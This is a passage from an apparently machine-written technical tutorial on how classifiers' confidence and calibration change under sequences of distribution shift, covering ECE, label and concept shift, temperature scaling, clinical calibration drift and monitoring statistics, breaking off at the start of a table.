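# Calibration stability of classifiers under sequential distribution shift

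## Confidence, calibration and sequences of shifts

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most classifiers also give each class a probability, and the probability of the class they pick is the *confidence* of the prediction. People use confidence to make decisions, as with the diagnostic system described in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017), which passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. This works only as long as predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten.

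Calibration stability concerns how well a classifier's confidence continues to match its accuracy as its inputs change during use. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with an example of such a change. In August, a team trains a pneumonia classifier on the previous year's X-rays, of which 0.1% come from patients with pneumonia. For several months the classifier marks about 0.1% of patients as positive. In January it marks 5%, and since nobody has altered the program, the patient population must have changed.

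The classifier's average confidence should probably have fallen between August and January, even though a constant average looks dependable. In August almost every patient is healthy, so a confidence close to 1 is usually justified. In January many more patients are ill and more of the X-rays are doubtful.

### Confidence and calibration in a single stage

Suppose the deployment is divided into stages, such as weeks, months or batches, and the inputs in each stage can be treated as a sample from one distribution. For stage $t$, the average confidence $m_t$ is the mean confidence over all inputs, and the accuracy $a_t$ is the share of predictions that are correct. The *confidence gap* is $m_t - a_t$, and a positive gap means the classifier is overconfident. *Confidence drift* is the change in average confidence from one stage to another. Anyone with the classifier's outputs can compute $m_t$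 the same day, but computing $a_t$ requires true labels. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that in clinics these labels often come late, cost a lot or never arrive.

Calibration asks for more than a small gap. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

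where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of all predictions made at 0.8, 80% should be right, and the same must hold at 0.6 and at 0.95. This is *top-label* calibration, because it looks only at the class the classifier picked. *Class-wise* calibration applies the test to each class separately: among inputs that receive a pneumonia probability of 0.8, 80% should have pneumonia. Take 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 50 are "pneumonia" with 30 correct and 50 are "no pneumonia" with all 50 correct. Eighty of the hundred are right, so top-label calibration is perfect at that level. Yet a doctor who treats on the strength of a "pneumonia" at 0.8 will be wrong two times in five. A stricter version still, canonical calibration, conditions on the whole list of class probabilities at once.

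No finite sample contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8137 to check the condition there. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the weighted mean of the absolute differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

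with $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions in bin $b$. Take a stage of 100 predictions. The classifier makes 60 of them at confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The differences are 0.10 and 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08.$$

Average confidence is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.78$, accuracy is $74/100 = 0.74$, and the confidence gap is 0.04. The gap is half the ECE because the classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, so the two errors partly cancel when averaged. For any choice of bins, the absolute gap can equal the ECE but never exceed it.

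ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A single bin holding all 100 predictions would give an ECE of 0.04, because the cancellation would then happen inside the bin. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe this dependence and the metric's sensitivity to small test sets as a major limitation of ECE. This limitation matters more when the stages of a deployment differ in sample size, because that may account for part of the difference between their ECE values.

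The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the class probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the 100 predictions above, it is 0.194 if there are two classes and the score averages over both. The score is *proper*, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the probabilities given are the true ones. However, it does not measure calibration alone. If the classifier had given 0.80 and 0.65 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, its calibration in both groups would have been perfect, but the score would still be 0.187. Nearly all of the original 0.194 therefore reflects how hard the cases are to tell apart. A rise in the Brier score from one stage to the next may mean worse calibration or only harder inputs.

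### How the data change

A stage's distribution covers inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ together, and one can factor it in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts the possible changes by these factors. Under *covariate shift*, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a hospital might start to admit older patients, while any given X-ray still carries the same chance of pneumonia as before.

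Under *label shift*, the class proportions $P(Y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In a winter outbreak of pneumonia, for example, more patients have the disease, but it looks the same on an X-ray. Lipton and colleagues regard this as the natural assumption for diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms. Label shift can change the correct confidence for an identical input. Suppose a finding is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that finding has about a 1% chance of pneumonia if the overall rate is 0.1% in August, and about a 34% chance if the rate is 5% in January. The correct confidence in "no pneumonia" for the same X-ray therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.66, but an unaltered classifier will give the same confidence in both months.

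*Concept shift* is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a label given the input. Dolin and colleagues list new medical guidelines among its causes. If the criteria for a diagnosis change, an old X-ray can get a different label. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of an unaltered classifier's outputs, and the shift cannot be detected from its confidence.

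The names vary widely between authors. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift" and "real concept drift" as synonyms, while *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, including covariate shift.

Real changes seldom fit one category. Roschewitz and colleagues, for instance, test on chest X-rays where the scanner, patient population and disease prevalence all change. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the categories can also overlap, since the assumptions of covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input fully determines the label. Unlabelled data alone cannot show how the relation between inputs and labels has changed, and Lipton and colleagues stress that correcting a classifier from such data is impossible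 without some assumption about what stays constant.

A deployed classifier meets a series of such changes, and their timing matters. Cerqueira and colleagues describe each change by its start and end points. In an *abrupt* change the two coincide, as when a hospital swaps its scanner overnight. In a *gradual* change, inputs come from both the old and new distributions for a while, with a growing share from the new one. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) distinguish gradual change from *incremental* change, which passes through intermediate distributions without a clear boundary, though they add that some researchers treat incremental change as a variant of gradual change. *Recurring* changes bring back an earlier distribution. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of public transport use on weekdays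 and at weekends, and winter pneumonia would be another.

The assumption that each stage is a sample from one distribution fits less well when change is gradual. If half of a month's inputs come from an old population with a gap of +0.10 and half from a new one with a gap of −0.10, the gap for the whole month is zero. Shorter stages would separate the two populations, but each stage would contain fewer predictions.

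All this assumes a *frozen* classifier, one whose parameters do not change after release. Any change in its confidence then comes from the data, so one can infer from the January figures that the patients had changed. This inference fails for an *updated* classifier, because its parameters have changed too. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish active methods, which update the classifier after a detector signals a change, from passive methods, which update it continuously. Li, Piccoli and colleagues, in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, study classifiers that train on one stage after another and cannot keep all the earlier data. Such a classifier may lose its calibration on an earlier distribution, even if that distribution has not changed, because later training has overwritten what it had learned. This loss matters if the distribution recurs.

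### Adjusting confidence after training

*Recalibration* uses labelled examples held back from training to refit the map from a classifier's scores to probabilities, without changing the classifier itself. Histogram binning, one of the simplest forms, replaces each confidence in a bin with the accuracy observed there, so in the 100-prediction example 0.9 would become 0.80 and 0.6 would become 0.65. Matrix scaling fits a full linear transformation of the *logits*, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. A more flexible method can make calibration worse. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% before correction, 2.7% after histogram binning and 25.5% after matrix scaling. They attributed the last figure to overfitting, because the number of parameters in matrix scaling grows with the square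 of the number of classes.

*Temperature scaling* recalibrates a classifier by dividing all its logits by a single parameter, the temperature $T$, usually chosen to maximize the likelihood of the held-back labels. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88 without scaling and 0.73 with $T = 2$. Scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. On the same CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling reduced ECE to 1.3%.

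A single temperature parameter still has limits. Mattei and Loureiro describe a variant that picks $T$ so that average confidence equals accuracy. If the 100 predictions above come from a two-class problem, a temperature of about 1.28 does this. The ECE remains at about 0.057, because this temperature lowers confidence in both the overconfident group and the group that was already underconfident.

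Guo and colleagues assume that the training data, the held-out examples and the later inputs all come from one distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports, from an earlier comparison of methods, that calibration often worsens under shift. A temperature fitted once, for example on data from August, does not adjust when the distribution changes in later months.

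### Steady confidence, steady error and low error

A classifier's confidence can be stable while its calibration changes, and its calibration can be stable but poor. The table follows three invented classifiers through three stages. For simplicity, each classifier gives the same confidence to every input in a stage, so its ECE is the absolute difference between that confidence and its accuracy.

| Classifier | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
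|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0, 0.10, 0.20 |
| B | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| C | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.89, 0.81, 0.69 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |

Classifier A has steady average confidence, but its calibration error is neither steady nor low. Classifier B has calibration stability, meaning that its calibration error stays the same from stage to stage, but the error is large. Classifier C has low calibration error throughout, and its average confidence falls by 0.20 because its accuracy falls by the same amount. Calibration error that is low in every stage must also be fairly steady, but there are no other implications among steady confidence, steady calibration error and low calibration error.

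A hospital that sends doubtful X-rays to a radiologist would want C. It could also use B if it knew the history, because it could subtract the constant overstatement of 0.15. It could not work out the direction of the correction from ECE alone, because ECE uses the absolute value of the gap. C, for example, has the same ECE in all three stages, although it is overconfident by 0.01 in the first and third and underconfident by 0.01 in the second. If those errors were 0.15, a correction that suited one stage would double the error in the next. Any record of a deployment should therefore include the signed confidence gap alongside the ECE.

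Calibration error can also stay constant when the input distribution shifts. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, a given score corresponds to the same class frequency before and after the shift if and only if the inputs that receive it have the same average true probability. Their example has a single numerical input $x$, which follows a bell curve centred on −0.5 in one stage and on +0.5 in the next. For $x$ between −2 and 2, the classifier gives the first class a probability of $1 - 0.25x^2$, and the true probability is $1 - 0.5|x|$. A score of 0.75 occurs at $x = -1$ and at $x = 1$, and the true probability is 0.5 at both points. The shift makes $x = 1$ more common and $x = -1$ rarer, so the true probability for that score remains 0.5. Because the two bell curves mirror each other, calibration error, average confidence and accuracy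 all stay constant, even though a score of 0.75 is too high by 0.25 in both stages.

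## How a fixed classifier's confidence changes as its inputs shift

In most experiments with shifted inputs, a fixed classifier's average confidence falls but its accuracy falls further, so it becomes overconfident. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the kind of shift, and some shifts change only one of them.

### Why confidence lags behind accuracy

For a classifier with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ that predicts class $j$, the softmax function gives the confidence

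$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq j} e^{-(z_j - z_k)}}.$$

This formula depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4 and 1 give the same confidence, 0.95, as logits of 14 and 11. It doesn't account for whether the training data included similar inputs. An unfamiliar input gets low confidence only if its logits happen to be close together, and the training loss doesn't ensure this because it covers only training inputs.

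Suppose, as an invented example, that a network reduces each image to one number $x$, and that $x$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each of two equally common classes, with mean −1 in the first and +1 in the second. The true log-odds of the second class are then $2x$. If the network has learned these log-odds exactly, its two logits differ by $2|x|$, it is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.84. Fewer than 1 in 700 training images have $|x| > 4$. Yet an image with $x = 10$ gets logits 20 apart and a confidence within a few billionths of 1, although the training data contained nothing like it.

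If fog halves the difference between the classes, so that the bell curves sit at −0.5 and +0.5, accuracy falls to 0.69 but average confidence falls only to 0.80. If a faulty camera instead doubles the standard deviation, accuracy also falls to 0.69, but average confidence rises to 0.88 because the noise scatters images further from zero. The true log-odds are now $x$ in the fog and $x/2$ with the faulty camera, so correcting the confidence would require a temperature of 2 for the fog and 4 for the camera. Neither temperature would give correct confidence on the original images.

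Both changes are covariate shift in terms of the images, since fog doesn't change a truck's correct label. They harm calibration because a given value of $x$ no longer corresponds to the same class probability. Covariate shift can also be harmless. If the network received the same kinds of image in different proportions, with more of them near $x = 0$, its confidence would fall by exactly as much as its accuracy.

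Ordinary training makes the lag worse. For a two-class example that the network already gets right, with logits $d$ apart, the usual cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-d})$. This loss keeps shrinking as $d$ grows, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked this in the image network ResNet-50 over 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. ECE on validation images was lowest at about pass 60. They grouped the images by their confidence at that point. Confidence stayed high for images where it was already high, and rose almost to the same level for images where it had been low. Accuracy improved only slightly over the same period.

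When inputs are far from the decision boundary, a shift can bring them considerably closer with little effect on confidence. If the distance falls from 8 to 5 logits, for example, two-class confidence falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993.

The same authors' results for a language model fit this account. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, and then tested it on other sets. On ARC-Easy, its accuracy was 92.8% and its ECE 6.5%. On CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge, accuracy was 72.1% and ECE 25.4%. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. Under that assumption, average confidence fell by about 2 points, from 99.4% to 97.5%, while accuracy fell by more than 20. On SciQ, accuracy was 92.4% and ECE 6.7%, both close to the ARC-Easy values.

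Xie and colleagues also trained the model with two extra loss terms that hold its predictions close to those of the early, better calibrated copy. This reduced ECE to 1.7% on ARC-Easy and 12.5% on CommonsenseQA, but the error was still about seven times as large after the shift as before it.

### Label shift: the correction and what it needs

Bayes' rule gives a general correction for label shift. Let $\pi$ be the share of the positive class in the data for which the classifier is calibrated. In odds form, the rule reads

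$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Label shift leaves the first factor on the right alone and changes $\pi$ to a new share $\pi'$. Taking logarithms before and after the change and subtracting gives the corrected probability $p'$ in terms of the old one, $p$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

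A calibrated probability of 0.70 at a base rate of 0.5 should fall to 0.37 when the base rate falls to 0.2. The correction adds the change in the base rate's log-odds, from 0 to −1.39, to the prediction's log-odds of 0.85, which gives −0.54. Since the corrected probability is below one half, the classifier should now predict the negative class, with a confidence of 0.63. Temperature scaling could not have changed the predicted class. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

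An uncorrected classifier can look perfectly calibrated throughout a shift. When the share of the positive class falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in the earlier example of two bell curves at −1 and +1, accuracy stays at 0.84 because the classifier is equally accurate on both classes. Average confidence also stays at 0.84. Among predictions made with confidence 0.70, 38% are now predictions of the positive class and 62% of the negative. The positive predictions are right 37% of the time and the negative ones 90% of the time, so 70% are right overall. Top-label ECE is therefore zero before and after the shift, even though a positive prediction at 0.70 is now wrong more often than right. Only a class-wise check would reveal this error. Correcting the probabilities would raise accuracy to 0.89.

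The formula requires the new base rate and is valid only if the inputs within each class look the same as before. It also carries over any earlier calibration error. If, before the shift, the classifier gave 0.90 to inputs whose true probability was 0.70, the formula would change 0.90 to 0.69, when the right answer is 0.37.

### Concept shift: accuracy falls and confidence stays put

Write $c(x)$ for the confidence that a frozen classifier gives to input $x$, and $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class it picks. Average confidence and accuracy in stage $t$ are

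$$m_t = E_t[c(X)], \qquad a_t = E_t\bigl[P_t(Y = \hat{y}(X) \mid X)\bigr].$$

The labels appear only in the accuracy $a_t$, so a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ alone can change accuracy by any amount without changing any confidence.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier predicts "no disease" for 800 of 1,000 patients with confidence 0.95, and "disease" for the other 200 with confidence 0.90. Its accuracy and average confidence are both 0.94. A new guideline then narrows the definition of the disease so that only 40% of the 200 still have it, without changing the diagnoses of the other 800. Accuracy falls to 0.84 and ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, but the confidence values for the next 1,000 similar patients have the same distribution as before, with an average of 0.94.

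### Images corrupted by degrees

*Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compares uncertainty estimates under dataset shift. Later studies regularly cite it, as Xie and colleagues do for the finding that recalibration after training performs poorly under shift. Many experiments since then have used test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich made by damaging standard test images in 15 ways, such as blur, noise, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The versions for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are called CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

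In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three transformer networks with ordinary cross-entropy and tested them on clean and corrupted images. The table gives accuracy and ECE in per cent, with results on corrupted images averaged over all corruption types and severities.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100-C |
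|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 98.5, ECE 0.8 | 90.2, ECE 5.5 | 90.8, ECE 3.3 | 73.9, ECE 9.8 |
| Swin-Tiny | 97.9, ECE 1.0 | 84.6, ECE 8.4 | 87.8, ECE 2.9 | 64.4, ECE 14.2 |
| DeiT-Small | 97.9, ECE 1.1 | 89.1, ECE 5.8 | 87.7, ECE 3.1 | 68.4, ECE 10.5 |

In all six comparisons, ECE rose by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points for each point of accuracy lost. If the networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. Older networks trained from scratch did much worse. For example, a DenseNet-121 classified 48.4% of CIFAR-100-C images correctly with an ECE of 41.2%, which would put its average confidence near 90%.

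Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out validation images, gave mixed results in the same study. For the DenseNet-121, it reduced ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 41.2% to 13.3% but increased it on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images from 25.8% to 36.2%. A temperature below 1 would explain the increase. If the network was underconfident on the validation images, scaling would have raised its confidence, but its confidence on the shifted images needed to be lowered.

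Zhang and colleagues' method removes fine detail from some of the training images. They reason that networks rely on such detail and that shifts tend to alter it. When a training step would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images, the method removes the conflicting part of the step. With the filter alone, ECE was fairly stable but large, at 11.5% on clean CIFAR-10 and 9.8% on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. They attribute the clean-image error to underconfidence. With both parts of the method, ECE was lower but less stable, at 0.7% on clean images and 6.8% on corrupted ones.

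The results for these methods are similar when broken down by severity. Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on clean images and at each of the five corruption levels, and they report that their method keeps ECE low at all of them and helps most clearly under strong corruption. Xie and colleagues' method had a lower ECE than most of the methods they compared it with at every level of both CIFAR sets.

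The severity scale helps such experiments isolate the cause of a change in confidence. Each level uses the same test images, labels and class proportions, so any change must come from the damage to the pixels. For the same reason, levels 1 to 5 don't represent successive stages of a deployment. In practice, a camera is unlikely to meet fog that thickens steadily over five weeks, with snow and blur equally common and class proportions fixed. A curve of ECE against severity shows how calibration error varies with the level of corruption, but not how quickly corruption develops in practice, whether it recurs or what else changes with it.

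Gains on artificially corrupted images also don't always carry over to real shifts. When Zhang and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 with AugMix, which heavily alters the training images, it had the highest accuracy of all methods on CIFAR-10-C, and ECE fell from 23.5% to 11.0%. On Camelyon17, where the network looks for tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, AugMix lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 71.0% and raised ECE from 12.2% to 17.0%.

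### Natural shifts

The widest comparison on natural shifts comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 models on eight image tasks with between 2 and 345 classes. Each task pairs a training distribution with one or more shifted test sets:

- Living17 and Entity30 keep broad categories of object but change the subgroups within them.
- A wildlife task changes the location of the camera traps.
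- DomainNet replaces photographs with sketches, paintings and clip art.
- The mammography task changes the scanner, and the tissue task changes the way laboratories stain their samples.
- The chest X-ray and retina tasks change equipment, patient population and disease prevalence together. The retina images come from the United States, India and France, and from equipment that ranges down to mobile phones.

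The researchers compared five training losses: plain cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, entropy regularization, and a combination of the last two. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. Label smoothing softens each training label slightly. At the strength they used, the target for the true class in a two-class problem is 0.975 instead of 1. Entropy regularization rewards the network for spreading its probability over the classes. Label smoothing and entropy regularization both limit how far the logits grow, while plain cross-entropy does not. In the two-class case, the loss for an unambiguous example is lowest when the logits are about 3.7 apart under label smoothing and about 10 apart under entropy regularization at the study's setting.

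Without any later recalibration, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of plain cross-entropy. Neither component alone was as consistent, and accuracy was similar for all five losses. The researchers fixed the strengths in advance for all tasks because in practice nobody can tune them on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

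With recalibration, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy, and the data used to fit the recalibration mattered more. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to this data and labelled them with equal probability for every class. Adding the textures improved calibration under shift on every task, even for medical images that look nothing like them. The best amount was about a tenth of the size of the ordinary validation set. Plain temperature scaling with the added textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

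On five of the tasks, settings that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on unshifted images. Evenly spread labels favour a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on all inputs, including familiar ones. In the bell-curve example, a temperature of 2 would be right in fog but too high in clear weather. In a sequence of stages, such a setting would move some of the calibration error from the later stages to the first.

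Fine-tuning a large pretrained model instead of training from scratch also improved calibration both before and after the shift, as did using an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models. For ensembles, scaling each of three models before averaging gave better calibration under shift than scaling the average, and adding textures often made calibration worse.

These shifts are real, but most of the test sets have no order in time. The mammography task, for example, has six test sets, one per scanner or image type, and their order is arbitrary. The study can therefore help someone choose between methods before release, but it doesn't give a rate of change.

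### Evidence in order of time

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained classifiers on all data up to a given date, froze them and tested them on each later period. One dataset contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, labeled by sex. Convolutional networks, which build up their features from small patches of the image, reached about 93% accuracy on the last period they were trained on and lost almost 14 points on average in later years. A simple network without this structure started at 69% and lost 7 points. Over the longest gaps, all the models approached 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. On another dataset, which sorts scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points on a ranking metric.

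The pace of decline depends heavily on the task and the architecture, and high initial accuracy does not predict it. The experiment measured only accuracy or prediction error, so it does not show how far these models' confidence fell along with their performance, or how large their confidence gap was.

Medicine has longer records of calibration itself. Clinical studies usually follow a predicted *risk*, the probability of an event such as death, and assess discrimination and calibration separately. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients. The common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random patient who has the event gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient who does not. *Perioperative risk scores* describes two summaries of calibration. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the actual event rate. The calibration slope shows whether the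 predictions are too spread out. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

A classifier can lose calibration without losing discrimination. The label-shift formula, for example, adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds, so the correct risks all change but the ranking of patients stays the same.

The classic evidence comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, by Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), compares seven methods of predicting death within 30 days, using models built on 2006 admissions. The thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* covers both this outcome and hospital-acquired acute kidney injury. For both outcomes, every type of model maintained its discrimination but lost calibration over time. The kidney-injury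 models, built on 2003 admissions, all increasingly overpredicted risk over the next nine years.

A model that overpredicts the risk of a rare event is underconfident in the class it predicts. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk when only 5% go on to have the event. It predicts "no event" with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.95, so the confidence gap is −0.05. Any comparison of clinical results with the image experiments has to account for the fact that overpredicted risk here means a negative confidence gap.

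The thesis also reports that random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks drifted less than regression models, but this does not seem to be a general rule. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept a slope of about 1 in later periods, while random forests and another tree-based method had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. The data and tuning probably matter as much as the type of model.

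A change of site can also worsen a classifier's calibration while its ranking stays good. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tests a random forest for thyroid cancer on patients from another area. Its AUROC was close to 0.90, but only 61 events occurred for every 100 it had predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.30. Correcting that slope with temperature scaling would take a temperature of about 3.3, and the average prediction would also have to shift. The test compares two places at one time, so it is little evidence of how fast calibration changes within a hospital.

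Some models also keep their calibration over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examines models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. It compares predicted and observed rates in bins with equal numbers of patients. AUROC was stable over the years for all three, but calibration appeared to shift only for sepsis and delirium.

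*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), the most recent study of this kind, compared four systems in clinical use at one large healthcare organization with their results at validation. The models, input variables and decision thresholds stayed the same, and the study excluded any system that had been retrained or adjusted. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any change in discrimination was detectable. Monthly calibration was more strongly associated with changes in workflow, such as missing inputs and late data, than with changes in the patients.

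That last finding suggests workflow changes as a possible cause of drift, which tests on corrupted images leave out. If a laboratory starts to deliver a test result an hour later, a system may have to predict without it, and its confidence will change even though the patients are the same. But the study is observational and covers a single organization, so it cannot establish that the workflow changes caused the drift. The order in which calibration and ranking appeared to change also depends partly on the measures used, since a small change in calibration may be easier to detect than an equally important change in ranking. Labels also arrived late, which delayed the monthly calibration figures.

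## Measuring confidence drift and interpreting it

Confidence drift is easy to measure because it requires no labels, but it is harder to interpret. The same drop in average confidence can match the drop in accuracy when inputs get harder, or be far too small when they get much harder, and telling which has happened requires labels.

### Keeping the record

The operator first sets the boundaries of the stages, for example calendar months, before looking at any confidence values. Otherwise it is easy to pick boundaries that make the confidence series look flat. For each stage $t$, the operator saves every prediction with its confidence and the classifier version, and computes the average confidence $m_t$. When labels arrive, the operator also computes the accuracy $a_t$, the signed gap $m_t - a_t$ and the ECE, using the same ECE bins in every stage.

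Labels often arrive for only some cases. Suppose a hospital confirms the diagnosis of 60 out of 400 patients, mostly those who came back because they were still ill. The gap should then be the difference between accuracy and average confidence on those 60, since the average confidence over all 400 describes a different group. The gap may still be different for the other 340.

Three numbers summarize how confidence moves over $T$ stages:

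$$d_t = m_t - m_{t-1}, \qquad D_t = m_t - m_1, \qquad V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

The successive change $d_t$ shows when confidence moved, and the change from the first stage, $D_t$, shows how far it is from where it started. The total movement $V_T$ adds up the sizes of all the steps, regardless of direction. If average confidence alternates between 0.90 on weekdays and 0.80 at weekends, five stages give $D_5 = 0$ but $V_5 = 0.40$. If confidence only falls, $V_T$ equals the absolute value of $D_T$. Once the labels are in, computing the same three quantities for accuracy shows whether accuracy and confidence moved together.

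### How much of the movement is noise

Each stage is a sample, so $m_t$ would vary a little even if nothing had changed. If the confidences in a stage have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their mean over $n$ cases is $s/\sqrt{n}$. With 400 cases and a standard deviation of 0.15, that is

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.0075, \qquad \text{against} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

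for an accuracy of 0.8. Accuracy is noisier because each case counts as either 0 or 1, while most confidences lie fairly close together. Measuring accuracy as precisely as average confidence would take about 2,840 labels instead of 400.

The change between two stages of 400 cases each has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single stage, or 0.011 for average confidence and 0.028 for accuracy. A fall of 0.03 in average confidence is therefore probably real, while an equal fall in accuracy could easily be chance. Within one stage, the gap between average confidence and accuracy has a standard error of about 0.0185 if the classifier is calibrated, so a gap of 0.03 is weak evidence of overconfidence.

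All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 400 X-rays come from 100 patients with four nearly identical images each, the real standard errors are almost twice as large.

Noise affects the total movement $V_{12}$ most, because steps in opposite directions don't cancel in it. Over twelve months of 400 cases each, with no real change, $V_{12}$ would be about 0.09, while $D_{12}$ would typically be about 0.01. The operator can estimate the baseline for $V_{12}$ by shuffling the cases at random between the months and recomputing it many times.

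ECE also adds up absolute values, so it too is sensitive to sample size. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier spreads its confidences evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the operator sorts 400 cases into ten equal bins. The accuracy in each bin of 40 will differ from its true value by about 0.05 on average, so the measured ECE will be about 0.05. With 4,000 cases, it would be about 0.016.

### Why average confidence has to follow accuracy

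The rule that the absolute gap never exceeds the ECE has a short proof. Average confidence and accuracy are weighted means of the same quantities in the bins, so

$$|m_t - a_t| = \Bigl|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)\Bigr| \le \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b| = \text{ECE}_t.$$

The middle step uses the triangle inequality. The two sides are equal when the classifier is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin.

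Applying this bound to two stages, $s$ and $t$, gives

$$\bigl|(m_t - m_s) - (a_t - a_s)\bigr| \le \text{ECE}_s + \text{ECE}_t,$$

because the left side is the difference between the two gaps. If calibration is perfect in both stages, the right side is zero and average confidence must change by exactly as much as accuracy. A flat average is then right only if accuracy is flat too. If accuracy falls by 0.30 while average confidence stays the same, the two ECEs must add up to at least 0.30, so at least one of them is 0.15 or more.

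Average confidence can follow accuracy perfectly even when a classifier is miscalibrated, because overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others. The operator still needs to compare confidence with accuracy in each bin to find these errors.

### Two classifiers over five stages

The table shows an invented deployment in which two classifiers have the same accuracy in every stage.

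| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence of A | Gap of A | Confidence of B | Gap of B |
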